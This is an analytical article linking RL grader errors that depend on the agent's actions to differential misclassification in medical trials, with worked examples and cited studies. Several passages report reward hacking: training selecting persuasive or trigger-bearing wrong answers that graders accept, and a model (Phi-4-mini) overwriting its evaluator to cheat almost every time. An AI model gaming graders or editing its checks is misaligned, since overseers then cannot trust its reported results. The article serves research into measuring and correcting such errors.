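# Feedback errors that depend on the agent's own actions, and why they resist correction

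## Feedback as a measurement that can go wrong

In reinforcement learning, a system produces a response, someone or something grades it, and training makes well-graded responses more likely. Some grading mistakes are random, but others depend on what the system did. For example, a grader may be easier to fool with a long, confident answer than with a short one, and training can then push the system towards long, confident answers. Epidemiologists face the same problem in medical trials when the treatment changes how accurately someone records the outcome. They call it differential outcome misclassification, and they have developed ways to measure it, correct for it and put limits on the error it causes.

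### How training uses a score

Training changes the policy. In a language model, this is the rule, stored in the model's parameters, that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) treat the prompt as the situation and the response as the action.

The score can come from several sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Their time is expensive, so developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a network that can score any response, and train the policy against its scores. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the human judges with a language model. For mathematics and code, a program can often assign the score by comparing the final answer with an answer key or running the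 code against tests, which researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The word "grader" covers the person, the reward model, the language model and the checking program.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), into four steps. The current policy writes a group of responses to one prompt. The grader scores each response, say 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. It then adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses that scored above the average more probable and those that scored below it less probable.

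Suppose the grader accepts three responses out of eight. The average is 0.375, so each accepted response gets a value of about +1.29 and each rejected one about −0.77. If one of the three accepted responses is wrong, it gets the same push as the two right ones, because the calculation doesn't depend on why the grader accepted it.

### True reward, recorded reward and the errors between them

The true reward is the score a response deserves under the standard the designer intends. The recorded reward is the score the grader gives, and training uses only that. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that even the true reward depends on which standard the designer chooses. If the designer wants valid reasoning, a grader errs when it accepts a correct answer reached through a flawed argument.

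When responses are either good or bad, a grader can make two kinds of error. The false-positive rate is the share of bad responses that it accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of good responses that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model grader that had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2% on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. Given 1,000 good and 1,000 bad responses, a grader with those rates would accept about 336 of the bad ones and reject about 162 of the good ones.

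| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good responses | 838 | 162 | 1,000 |
| Bad responses | 336 | 664 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of good responses that the grader accepts, here 0.838. Specificity is the share of bad responses that it rejects, here 0.664. Youden's index, J, is their sum minus one, or 0.502. It also equals the acceptance rate for good responses minus the rate for bad ones (0.838 − 0.336). A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that carries no information has a J of 0. A negative J means the grader accepts bad responses more often than good ones. A rule-based checker on the same problems rejected 10.4% of good answers and accepted no bad ones, for a J of 0.896.

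J is most useful when the chance of error depends only on the true reward. This is constant-rate error, which epidemiologists call nondifferential. The average recorded reward for any kind of response then equals the false-positive rate plus J times the share of those responses that are good. Suppose one kind of response is good 70% of the time and another 50% of the time. The grader in the table would accept about 69% of the first kind and 59% of the second. The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 10, which is J times its real size, but the better kind still scores higher. In the mathematical model of Rad and colleagues, errors of this type slow learning while J is above zero and reverse it only when J falls below zero.

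That guarantee fails when errors are action-dependent, meaning that their probability also depends on what the agent did. Two responses of equal merit can then have different chances of being misgraded. A single J no longer describes the grader, and a worse kind of response can outscore a better one.

### The same problem in a medical trial

A randomised trial assigns participants to treatment or control by chance. An assessor later records each participant's outcome, and the difference between the groups' averages estimates the treatment effect. If the assessor sometimes records the wrong outcome, the effect on the estimate depends on whether the mistakes follow the same pattern in both arms. *Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) defines error in an outcome as nondifferential if, for each true outcome, the probability of recording it correctly is the same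 at every level of treatment. The paper's example of a violation is a trial in which doctors and patients know who received which treatment, so the accuracy of the assessment can depend on the arm. The estimated effect may then be too large or too small.

The terms of the two fields line up as follows.

| Medical trial | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Action, or kind of response |
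| Outcome assessor, or the participant's own report | Grader |
| True outcome | True reward |
| Recorded outcome | Recorded reward |
| Treatment effect | Difference in average reward between two kinds of response |
| Differential misclassification | Action-dependent error |

Ackerman, Siddique and Stuart (2019), in *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction*, model a continuous recorded outcome as the true outcome plus an error whose mean may differ by arm. The bias in the estimated effect is then the mean error under treatment minus the mean error under control. If participants in both arms understate their intake by the same amount, the errors cancel. In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of the mean error is the signed bias of a kind of action, which is the average of recorded reward minus true reward.

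When scores are only 0 or 1, every error overrates a bad response or underrates a good one, so two kinds of response with different shares of good ones will have different signed biases even under constant-rate error. In the example above, the signed bias is about −1 point for the better kind and +9 points for the worse, and this difference is the shrinkage that J describes. Unequal signed bias therefore does not prove that the error is action-dependent. Proving that requires comparing responses of equal true merit.

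An assessor who knows which treatment a patient received can make differential errors, but does not always do so. *Reporting practices and impact of withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment on outcomes*, a 2026 study of trials in acute brain injury, includes simulations in which some outcomes are misclassified. In the simulated blinded trials, the observed effect always moved towards zero. In the unblinded ones, the direction and size of the bias varied with how ill the patients were and how well the treatment worked, and modestly effective treatments tended to look better than they were. Real trials provide weaker evidence that blinding matters. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, a systematic review, describes 15 trials, six of them with site investigators who knew the allocation, and reports no association between blinding and how far central re-assessment changed the result.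 A Cochrane review it discusses found weak evidence of one (p = 0.07).

### Diet trials, where the treatment reaches the measurement

Trials of dietary advice are a good medical comparison because the person being treated also supplies the measurement. Counsellors teach one group to eat less salt, and an interviewer later asks participants what they ate over the previous day (24-hour recall). A 24-hour urine collection would give a nearly unbiased figure, since about 86% of the sodium a person eats appears in the urine, but it is expensive and inconvenient for participants, so most trials rely on recall. Counselling may change the error in recall, and only in the group that receives it. Those participants may adjust their answers to look compliant, or they may report more accurately than before because they have learned to judge portions better.

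Pittman, Stuart and Siddique (2020), in *Characterizing Measurement Error in Dietary Sodium in Longitudinal Intervention Studies*, examined two American trials that had collected both dietary recalls and urine samples at the start and at about 6 and 18 months. They used data from 329 people counselled on sodium and 422 controls in the Trials of Hypertension Prevention (TOHP), and from 543 people in two counselled groups and 275 who received only general advice in PREMIER. Among TOHP participants who reported the same sodium intake, urinary sodium was 0.81 standard deviations lower in the counselled arm than in the control arm at 6 months, and 0.65 lower at 18 months. The corresponding gaps in PREMIER were 0.10 and 0.15, neither statistically significant.

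Some of the TOHP gap would probably appear even if counselling had changed nobody's reporting. Recall is noisy, so a single report is weak evidence about a person's intake, and the best estimate depends heavily on the average actual intake in their trial arm, which counselling had lowered. A cleaner test is to predict the report from the true intake, instead of the intake from the report.

Keogh, Carroll and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical issues related to dietary intake as the response variable*, fitted that kind of model to 751 people in another sodium trial, the Trial of Nonpharmacologic Intervention in the Elderly. They found some evidence that reporting differed by arm (p = 0.022). Their estimates also illustrate the bias formula. On the transformed scale they used, true intake averaged 4.61 in the usual-diet arm and 4.12 in the low-sodium arm, an effect of −0.49. The fitted equations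 imply average self-reports of 3.97 and 3.57, an effect of −0.40. The arms under-reported by 0.64 and 0.55 respectively, so self-report understates the benefit of the diet by the difference, 0.09.

Small changes in reporting can do more harm than that. Aaby and Siddique (2021), in *Effects of differential measurement error in self-reported diet*, simulated a two-arm trial with parameters taken from TOHP, in which counselling truly cut sodium by 22%. When they changed the slope linking reported to true intake in the counselled arm from −0.032 to −0.05 relative to the controls, the recorded cut became 32.4%. This small change matters because the slope multiplies a person's whole intake, which is about 8 on the simulation's logarithmic scale, while the effect of interest is only 0.25. Across their scenarios of differential error, the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect between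 0.6% and 89.8% of the time, and a larger sample does not remove the bias.

The direction of the error also cannot be known in advance. Aaby and Siddique describe a trial in which Espeland and colleagues found the most under-reporting at follow-up in the group that received the most intensive counselling, and attributed this to "subjective pressures to please staff". In another trial, Natarajan and colleagues found that counselling made self-reports more accurate. In a third, of young people with type 1 diabetes, there was no evidence of differential error.

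### Uneven error, a changed mix and a changed grader

It is easy to run together three situations that call for different measurements.

Uneven error means that the grader doesn't change, but it is more likely to misgrade some responses than others that deserve the same score. A program that matches text may accept "1/2" and reject "0.5". Gupta and Joshi report that some language-model graders approve a response containing only a colon. A wrongful acceptance like this is an exploitable false positive if the agent can learn to trigger it. The agent can learn this only if its policy already produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

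A grader's average error rate can change with the mix of answers it judges, even if it treats each kind of answer as before. If a grader accepts 5% of short wrong answers and 40% of long ones, and a tenth of the policy's wrong answers are long, its false-positive rate is 8.5%. If training raises the share of long answers among the wrong ones to seven tenths, the rate rises to 29.5%. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured case in which the specificity of a grader working without an answer key fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models it judged became stronger. That comparison was across different models, outside reinforcement learning, so it shows how a change of mix can affect a grader's error rate, but not how fast training causes such a change.

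A change in the mix of responses can change the false-positive rate only if the error rate varies among bad responses. Under constant-rate error, the false-positive rate stays the same, but the share of all verdicts that are wrong can still change. The grader in the table of counts errs on 34% of bad responses and 16% of good ones, so its overall error rate falls as the policy improves.

An agent can change the grader itself. If it can write to the files containing its tests, for example, it may edit the tests. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite its evaluator, and it ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. With human graders, it is harder to distinguish a changed grader from uneven error. The error is uneven if a flattering answer leads someone to misjudge that answer, but the grader has changed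 if months of such answers have shifted the person's standards. One way to tell is to have an old response graded again. The chance that the grader accepts it stays the same under uneven error or a changed mix, whereas a changed grader may treat it differently, and earlier measurements of the error rate no longer apply. Dietary counselling also changes the grader, because it alters the person who reports, even though it appears in the trial's data as error that differs between arms.

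### Selection for the recorded score

Differential error is an accident of the design in a diet trial, but training selects for it. The investigators in a trial choose the counselling because they expect it to change what people eat. They do not try a thousand versions and keep whichever produces the best-looking self-reports, whereas training does something close to that. Each update raises the probability of whatever scored above the group's average, so if a grader accepts 40% of long wrong answers and 5% of short wrong ones, the long ones become more common relative to the short ones with every round.

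A measurement of the grader's error can go out of date as the policy trains. Liu and colleagues note that a reward model can be accurate on average over the responses people have compared and still fail as a target, because optimisation concentrates on the responses that the model overrates most. Those responses may have been rare or absent when anyone last checked the model. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving far from the starting policy, which limits the search for overrated responses but does not end it. An epidemiologist who has measured the reporting error in both arms of a finished trial can apply the result to that trial, since its treatments will not change. But the same measurement on a policy in training describes a mix of responses that the next updates will replace, possibly with one that the grader judges less accurately.

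## How action-dependent errors reverse a comparison

A short piece of algebra shows when grading errors only shrink the difference between two kinds of response and when they reverse it.

### When error only shrinks the difference

Let p be the true success rate of one kind of response, meaning the share of those responses that are good. FP and FN are the grader's false-positive and false-negative rates on that kind. The grader accepts a response either because it is good and the grader recognises it, or because it is bad and slips through. The recorded success rate, q, adds the two:

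q = (1 − FN)p + FP(1 − p)

Since J = 1 − FN − FP, this simplifies to q = FP + Jp. Now take two kinds of response, with true rates p₁ and p₂, and suppose the grader has the same FP and the same FN on both. Subtracting one recorded rate from the other removes FP:

q₁ − q₂ = J(p₁ − p₂)

J is at most 1, so the error never enlarges the difference, and a J above 0 preserves the order.

Epidemiologists have used this result since the 1950s. Gullen, Bearman and Johnson (1968), in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies*, credit it to Rubin and colleagues and find it somewhat reassuring, because an investigator who ignores misclassification may miss a real difference between two groups but will not exaggerate one. If every error rate is below 50%, the group with the higher true rate of disease will also have the higher recorded rate. They also allowed for mistakes about which group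 a person belongs to. With two groups of equal size and a 10% chance of each type of mistake about both disease and group, the recorded difference is 64% of the true one, compared with 80% if only the disease labels were wrong. A developer who sorts responses into kinds with an imperfect classifier would shrink the recorded difference further in the same way.

Gullen and colleagues assumed that the error rates were the same in both groups, and their reassurance depends on it.

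### When error reverses the difference

If the grader's error rates differ between the two kinds of response, FP no longer cancels. It is then easier to work with the signed bias, b:

b = q − p = FP(1 − p) − FN × p

The recorded difference is then

q₁ − q₂ = (p₁ − p₂) + (b₁ − b₂)

This identity holds for any error rates. The order flips when the difference in signed bias has the opposite sign from the true difference and is larger in magnitude. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, derives the identity for experiments on language models and credits the underlying idea to two older papers. Bross (1954) asked how misclassification affects the conclusions of ordinary significance tests, and Copeland and colleagues (1977) worked out the bias it causes in estimates of relative risk.

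Suppose an agent can answer hard questions in two ways. It can answer carefully, showing its working and admitting doubt, or persuasively, writing fluently and sounding confident. The grader is strict with careful answers and easily fooled by persuasive ones.

| | Careful answers | Persuasive answers |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (p) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| False-positive rate (FP) | 0.05 | 0.50 |
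| False-negative rate (FN) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Good and accepted | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Bad and accepted | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Recorded success rate (q) | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Signed bias (b) | −0.04 | +0.28 |

Persuasive answers are actually 20 points worse, but they score 12 points better because the signed bias in their scores is 32 points higher (−20 + 32 = +12).

The grader in this example has a J of 0.85 on careful answers and 0.45 on persuasive ones, so within each kind it accepts good answers far more often than bad ones. On an equal mix of the two kinds it is right 80% of the time, with a J of 0.60, which would look respectable in an overall test. If its errors were constant at that level, the recorded gap would be 0.60 × −0.20 = −0.12, which has the right sign. The actual grader gives a gap of +0.12, and no overall accuracy figure would distinguish it from the grader with constant errors.

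Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, splits the error to show where the reversal comes from. If the grader treated persuasive answers as it treats careful ones, the gap of −0.20 would shrink to −0.17. The differences in error rates add 0.29, which brings the gap to +0.12. Of that 0.29, 0.27 comes from the false-positive rate, which is 45 percentage points higher on persuasive answers and applies to the 60% of them that are bad. The other 0.02 comes from the lower false-negative rate on persuasive answers. With the other numbers unchanged, the two kinds of answer would score equally if the false-positive rate on persuasive answers were 0.30, and any higher rate would make persuasive answers score higher.

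A difference in false-positive rates affects a comparison in proportion to the share of responses that are bad, so it matters most on hard tasks, where most attempts fail. Medical screening is similar, because most people screened do not have the disease. *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias*, a study of error rates in screening, found that most of the bias in a comparison of two proportions came from false positives, particularly from the difference between the two groups' false-positive rates.

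The belief that misclassification always makes an effect look smaller still persists, and van Smeden and colleagues list it among five myths about measurement error. *Benchmark Illusion (2026)* simulates three annotators labeling adverse events in a drug trial where the true effect is 1.0. The first makes random mistakes, which reduce the estimate to about 0.62. The second misses events in the treatment group, which lowers the estimate to 0.37, and the third misses events in the control group, which raises it to 1.43, although the two perform about equally well overall.

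Even constant-rate error shrinks estimated effects only on average, so chance can still make the estimate from a single dataset too large. Van Smeden and colleagues add that when data are noisy, people who keep only statistically significant results will tend to keep overestimates.

### How large the difference in error rates must be

The example's 45-point gap is large, but a much smaller gap can reverse a close comparison. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) considers a company that uses a language model to judge whether a change to its product is an improvement. Suppose the change raises the true success rate from 63% to 65%, and the judge correctly identifies 90% of good outputs and 95% of bad ones. If those rates were the same for both versions, the measured gain would be 1.7 points instead of 2. But if the judge correctly identifies only 87% of the new version's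 good outputs, it misses a further 3% of 65%, or 1.95 points, and the measured result is a loss of 0.25 points.

Schultzberg also shows that the distortion from unequal error rates can never exceed the difference in sensitivity or the difference in specificity, whichever is larger. If a developer can show that neither difference is more than 3 points, a recorded difference of more than 3 points has the right sign, apart from sampling error.

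Li observed a large reversal in data from tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated customer requests and a program checks whether the database ends up in the right state. On retail tasks, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 71.1% of attempts and one running on GPT-4o in 62.0%. Li then had four newer language models judge the same conversations. Three correctly rated the Claude agent higher but exaggerated its lead. The fourth, GPT-6 Sol, put the GPT-4o agent 17.8 points ahead, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.8 to 24.1.

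Much of the trouble seems to come from the Claude agent's habit of calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. The benchmark's written policy forbids this, but the database check doesn't test for it. The Claude agent broke the rule in every conversation, while the GPT-4o agent broke it in 43% of its successful retail conversations. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of the Claude agent's successful conversations and cited the rule in 31.7% of those rejections. It never cited the rule when it rejected the GPT-4o agent's successes. Whether the rejections that cited the rule are grading errors depends on whether the designer wants it enforced. If so, GPT-6 Sol was right about those conversations and the database check was too lenient. But GPT-6 Sol gave other reasons for about two thirds of the 350 rejections.

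In Li's data, exaggeration was more common than confident reversals of that kind. Three language models each compared 20 pairs of related agents, mostly successive versions, on a coding benchmark, for a total of 60 comparisons. In 11 of them, the judge's estimate had the opposite sign from the test-based estimate, but the pairs were so close that a judge with no bias towards either version would have produced about as many reversals. In eight comparisons, the judge's estimate showed an improvement that the test results could not establish. For one pair, the share of issues solved fell by 0.4 points in the tests, but one judge estimated a gain of 8.0 points and another a gain of 9.6.

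Li also proves that a comparison can reverse even if the judge treats both versions alike on every task, provided the judge is more accurate on some tasks than on others. Suppose a new version solves 10 tasks out of 100 that the old one failed, and fails 6 that the old one solved, for a true gain of 4 points. If J is 0.3 on the 10 tasks gained and 0.8 on the 6 lost, the expected recorded change is (10 × 0.3) − (6 × 0.8) = −1.8 points. GRPO partly avoids this because it compares responses to the same prompt, and within each prompt the better ones still score higher on average. But a habit that helps on some prompts and hurts on others can still be reinforced or discouraged overall because of where the grader is accurate.

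### A 5% error in one arm of a trial

Many reward models give a score on a continuous scale instead of accepting or rejecting. The medical counterpart is a trial whose outcome is a quantity, such as blood haemoglobin concentration. *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials* (Nab, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) starts from such a trial, in which Makrides and colleagues gave 216 pregnant women a low daily dose of iron and 214 a placebo. At delivery, haemoglobin averaged 6.9 grams per litre higher in the iron group, with a confidence interval of 4.4 to 9.3.

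That trial used blood from a vein. Field trials often use capillary blood, which is easier to collect but gives less accurate readings. Nab and colleagues asked how four patterns of error in such readings would have changed the trial's result.

| Error structure | Recorded value | Estimated treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | True value plus random noise | Right on average, but less precise |
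| Heteroscedastic | True value plus noise that is larger in one arm | Right on average, but with the wrong standard error |
| Systematic | True value multiplied or shifted in the same way in both arms, plus noise | Multiplied by the same factor; a shift alone cancels |
| Differential | True value multiplied or shifted differently in each arm, plus noise | Can be too large or too small |

The first simulated trials had 54 women in each arm. At that size, a trial without measurement error would miss the effect about 20% of the time. Classical noise raised that figure to 38% and left the average estimate at about 6.9. Inflating every reading by 5% and adding noise raised the average only to 7.2. Applying the 5% inflation to the iron group alone raised it to 13.3. Hardly any of these trials missed the effect, so by that measure they looked better than trials with perfect measurement. But if the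 supplement had done nothing, 48% of them would still have reported a significant effect, when the test should give only 5%.

As in Aaby and Siddique's simulated salt trial, the error inflates the whole measured level, not just the effect. The true averages are 120 in the placebo group and 126.9 in the iron group, a difference of 6.9. Inflating the iron group's average by 5% gives 133.2, so the recorded effect is 13.2. Of the excess, 6.0 comes from the 5% applied to the baseline of 120, and only about 0.3 from the 5% applied to the effect. If both groups are inflated by 5%, the baseline part cancels and only the 0.3 remains. A reward model that inflated the scores of one kind of response by 5% would do similar harm wherever typical scores were large compared with the differences between responses.

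In a second simulation, with 400 people per trial, the one-sided error biased the estimate by about 92%. When the recorded values followed the true ones closely (R² = 0.8, meaning one explains 80% of the variation in the other), the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect in only 0.7% of trials. With very noisy readings (R² = 0.2), the bias was the same, but the interval contained the true effect in 41% of trials because the noise made the intervals wider.

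Nab and colleagues then tried to correct the estimates using a calibration sample, a small separate group with both accurate and inaccurate measurements. Half of this group had to receive iron and half placebo, because an error that occurs only under iron can't be estimated from the placebo arm alone. They used the sample to estimate how recorded values relate to true ones in each arm, then inverted that relationship to correct the trial. The table gives the typical size (root mean square) of the remaining error in grams per litre, for a true effect of 6.9.

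| Calibration sample | R² = 0.8 | R² = 0.5 | R² = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (error ignored) | 6.5 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| 10 people | 52 | 949 | 2,658 |
| 20 people | 6.8 | 369 | 8,425 |
| 30 people | 2.9 | 1,080 | 1,570 |
| 40 people | 2.6 | 142 | 444 |
| 50 people | 2.3 | 4.5 | 92 |

With the best measurements and a sample of 20 people, the correction cut the average bias to 1.2%, but individual estimates still varied so much that the typical error was no smaller than without the correction. The correction clearly helped with 30 people, or with 50 when the measurements were of medium quality. With weak measurements, no sample size tested was large enough, and the correction made the estimates far worse.

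The huge numbers arise because the correction divides by an estimated slope, which is how much the recorded value rises when the true value rises by one unit. If the measurement is weak and the sample small, the estimated slope can be close to zero, which makes the corrected effect absurdly large. If the estimated slope is negative, the correction can change the sign of the effect. The intervals reflected this uncertainty. With weak measurements and 50 people, one standard method's intervals contained the true effect almost 99% of the time, but their average width was 170 grams per litre.

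### Good overall accuracy with unequal errors

Crayton's experiment shows how easily a standard accuracy check can miss the problem. Six language models each answered 180 questions about invented cities, films and scientists. The wording of the prompt varied across six conditions. In one, a neutral follow-up asked the model to reconsider, and in another, the follow-up insisted that the subject was real. An automatic scorer, which combined fixed rules with a language-model judge for ambiguous cases, marked whether each response made an unsupported claim about the invented subject. The experiment aimed to measure how much more often models made such claims under pressure, so the scorer corresponds to the grader and the prompt condition to the action.

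Crayton checked the scorer against labels from a separate language model, Mistral Large 3, on 288 responses, 48 from each condition. The two agreed on 92.4% of them. The scorer's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged responses that deserved a flag with the share of deserving responses that got one, was 0.916 out of 1. Most researchers would accept a scorer with those overall figures, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% in one condition to 33.3% in another.

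Those two rates come from only 1 mistake in 38 responses and 7 in 21. A statistical test did not rule out that the true rates were equal in all six conditions (p = 0.105). Crayton calculates that detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 292 responses without an unsupported claim per condition, several times as many as the check contained. The unequal rates are therefore a warning sign, but the check does not establish that the true rates differ.

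A second check gives better evidence. The scorer and the reference model both labelled the same 300 combinations of question and model under several prompts. By the scorer's labels, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than the neutral prompt. By the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points (interval −3.2 to 7.8). The scorer had therefore overstated the increase by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8), which was most of the apparent effect. Using a second language model as the reference also gave an increase of 2.3 points. A prompt that added an assertion that the thing existed did have an effect, which was 11.3 points by the scorer's labels and 7.0 by the reference labels. In a third comparison, the two sets of labels gave nearly the same difference, −16.3 and −16.7 points.

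None of the three comparisons changed sign, so this is exaggeration, not reversal. The reference labels also came from language models, and no human checked them. If both reference models make the same error, their agreement would not reveal it.

Crayton also tried to correct the 11.3-point difference using separate error rates for each prompt. The formula inverts q = FP + Jp by subtracting the false-positive rate from the recorded rate and dividing by J. A developer could in principle also apply it to rewards during training. The correction lowered the estimate to 3.2 points, compared with 7.0 from the reference labels. The interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7, so the corrected result was compatible with a large decrease, a large increase or no effect. The uncertainty came mainly from the 48 labelled responses per condition. In the condition that mattered most, the false-positive rate of 17.9%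 was estimated from 5 mistakes in 28 responses.

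## How training raises the error rate

In the example of careful and persuasive answers, the persuasive ones are 20 points worse but score 12 points higher. Someone who compared the scores once would draw one wrong conclusion, but training repeats that error at every update, and each update changes the mix of answers the grader judges next.

### True reward and bias in one gradient

Recorded reward, averaged over all the responses a policy might give, splits into two parts:

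expected recorded reward = expected true reward + expected signed bias

Training changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the left-hand side fastest. That direction is the gradient, written ∇, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

∇(recorded) = ∇(true) + ∇(bias)

A change that adds a point of bias therefore raises the recorded score as much as a change that adds a point of true reward, and the scores don't show which one occurred.

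Sometimes the bias term is harmless. If the grader overrates every response by the same amount, changing the mix of responses doesn't change the average bias, so its gradient is zero. Under constant-rate error, the average bias is FP on a bad response and −FN on a good one, so it drops by FP + FN, or 1 − J, when a good response replaces a bad one. The bias gradient is then −(1 − J)∇(true), and the total gradient is J∇(true). If J is above zero, the total gradient still points in the right direction but is weaker.

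When the feedback error depends on the agent's actions, the bias term can point in any direction. In the example, it outweighs the loss of true reward, so training keeps making persuasive answers more common.

### What J predicts in a simple model of selection

The simplest model of training treats it as natural selection among responses. Let π be the probability of a response, a the chance that the grader accepts it, and q the average of a over the policy's current responses. Each probability then grows in proportion to its advantage, a − q:

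rate of change of π = π(a − q)

The average of any fixed property of responses, such as length, changes at a rate equal to the property's covariance with a. This follows from multiplying both sides of the equation by the property and summing over all responses. A property therefore spreads if the responses that have it score above average. Biologists call this relation the Price equation, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses it to track language models' habits during training.

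Let the property be 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, so that its average is the true success rate, p. The average of property times acceptance is p × sensitivity, and q is p × sensitivity + (1 − p)FP. The covariance is therefore

p × sensitivity − p[p × sensitivity + (1 − p)FP] = p(1 − p)(sensitivity − FP) = p(1 − p)J

The true success rate p changes at the rate p(1 − p)J, even if the errors depend on the action. The policy therefore improves as long as J is above zero, meaning that the grader accepts the policy's good responses more often than its bad ones. But a positive J doesn't guarantee that the policy will keep improving, because J measures the grader's performance on the current policy's responses, and training changes those responses.

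The same algebra, applied to the bad responses alone, shows that the false-positive rate changes at a rate equal to the variance of a among them. Sensitivity changes at a rate equal to the variance of a among good responses. Because a variance is never negative, the false-positive rate in this model never falls and the false-negative rate never rises. Within each group, training favours the responses that the grader is most likely to accept. Under constant-rate error, a does not vary within either group, so neither rate changes.

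In the long run, the responses with the highest chance of acceptance take over, however rare they were at first. Suppose half of a policy's responses are good, 49% are ordinary bad responses, and 1% are bad responses containing a trigger. The grader accepts 90% of the good responses, 5% of the ordinary bad ones, and all of the triggered ones. J, the acceptance rate for good responses minus the rate for bad ones, starts at 0.83. True success climbs from 50% to 96% as the ordinary bad responses disappear. Then the triggered responses gradually displace the good ones because the grader accepts them slightly more often. Success is back at 50% after about six times as many updates as it took to reach the peak, and it keeps falling towards zero.

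The model also assumes that training can change the probability of each response separately, but a language model's parameters affect many responses at once. The language model may learn to sound confident without learning which of its confident answers are right. In the extreme case, training can only shift it between the careful and persuasive strategies, and its success rate within each stays fixed.

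| Persuasive share | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 8.3% | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| False-negative rate | 9.8% | 8.0% | 5.4% |
| J | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Expected signed bias | −0.02 | +0.12 | +0.26 |
| Recorded success | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| True success | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The grader stays the same in this table, and only the mix of answers changes. J stays well above zero throughout, while true success falls by 18 points.

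At the starting mix, p(1 − p)J is 0.198, which predicts rapid improvement. Of this, 0.199 comes from the grader's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones within each strategy, and −0.001 from the choice between strategies. A policy that can only switch strategies gets only the −0.001, and real policies fall somewhere between that and the full 0.198. If a policy can learn to get more answers right, it is pushed much harder to do so than to be persuasive, because a right careful answer has an 85-point advantage over a wrong one, while persuasion has only a 12-point advantage. The danger is greatest on problems that the policy cannot learn to solve, where style is the main thing left to improve.

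### Whether random errors only slow learning

Rad and colleagues derive a similar law for GRPO. With one good and one bad response, p changes at a rate proportional to [p(1 − p)]²J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The square appears because GRPO adjusts the parameters behind the probabilities, not the probabilities directly. In a version that penalises large changes in the probabilities, the factor p(1 − p) is not squared, as in the selection model. In both versions, the sign of J determines the direction of learning, and when J is zero the policy only drifts.

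Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect the "rate, not fate" of training as long as J is positive. With a J of 0.5, training would take about twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. A program ran each solution against tests, and the experimenters flipped some of its verdicts at random. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on the first attempt after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8%.

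| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results support the prediction about the sign of J, but they do not show whether noise only slows learning or also lowers the final accuracy. The noisy runs were behind when they stopped, which would happen in either case, and Rad and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say where the curves would have ended. Their own mathematics implies that a lower J does reduce the final accuracy if the developer penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, because training then settles where the penalty balances the reward. They left this penalty out of their experiments.

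*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports evidence against the claim. In its experiments, two smaller Qwen2.5 models trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with computing power added by sampling more responses to each prompt. The extra computing power did not recover the accuracy lost to noise, and each increase helped less than the one before. The test is indirect because more responses per prompt make each update more precise, whereas according to the theory, noisy training needs more updates.

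False positives did more harm than false negatives in the Python experiment, but less on GSM8K. The σ in the formula may explain the difference. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so an error that increases the spread weakens each update. When most answers are wrong, false positives increase the spread more. At a starting accuracy of 12.8%, learning under the formula is about 2.3 times as fast with the 70% false-negative rate as with the 70% false-positive rate. Once more than half of the answers are right, false negatives slow it more. That would fit the GSM8K result if those models got most of the problems right, which is plausible for school mathematics.

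J does not fully describe even random errors, because it also matters whether they occur together. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and scored each response by the share of tests it passed. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of responses to one prompt. This flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so each group's ranking is either correct or fully reversed. With a flip rate of f, the average advantage is 1 − 2f times the correct one.

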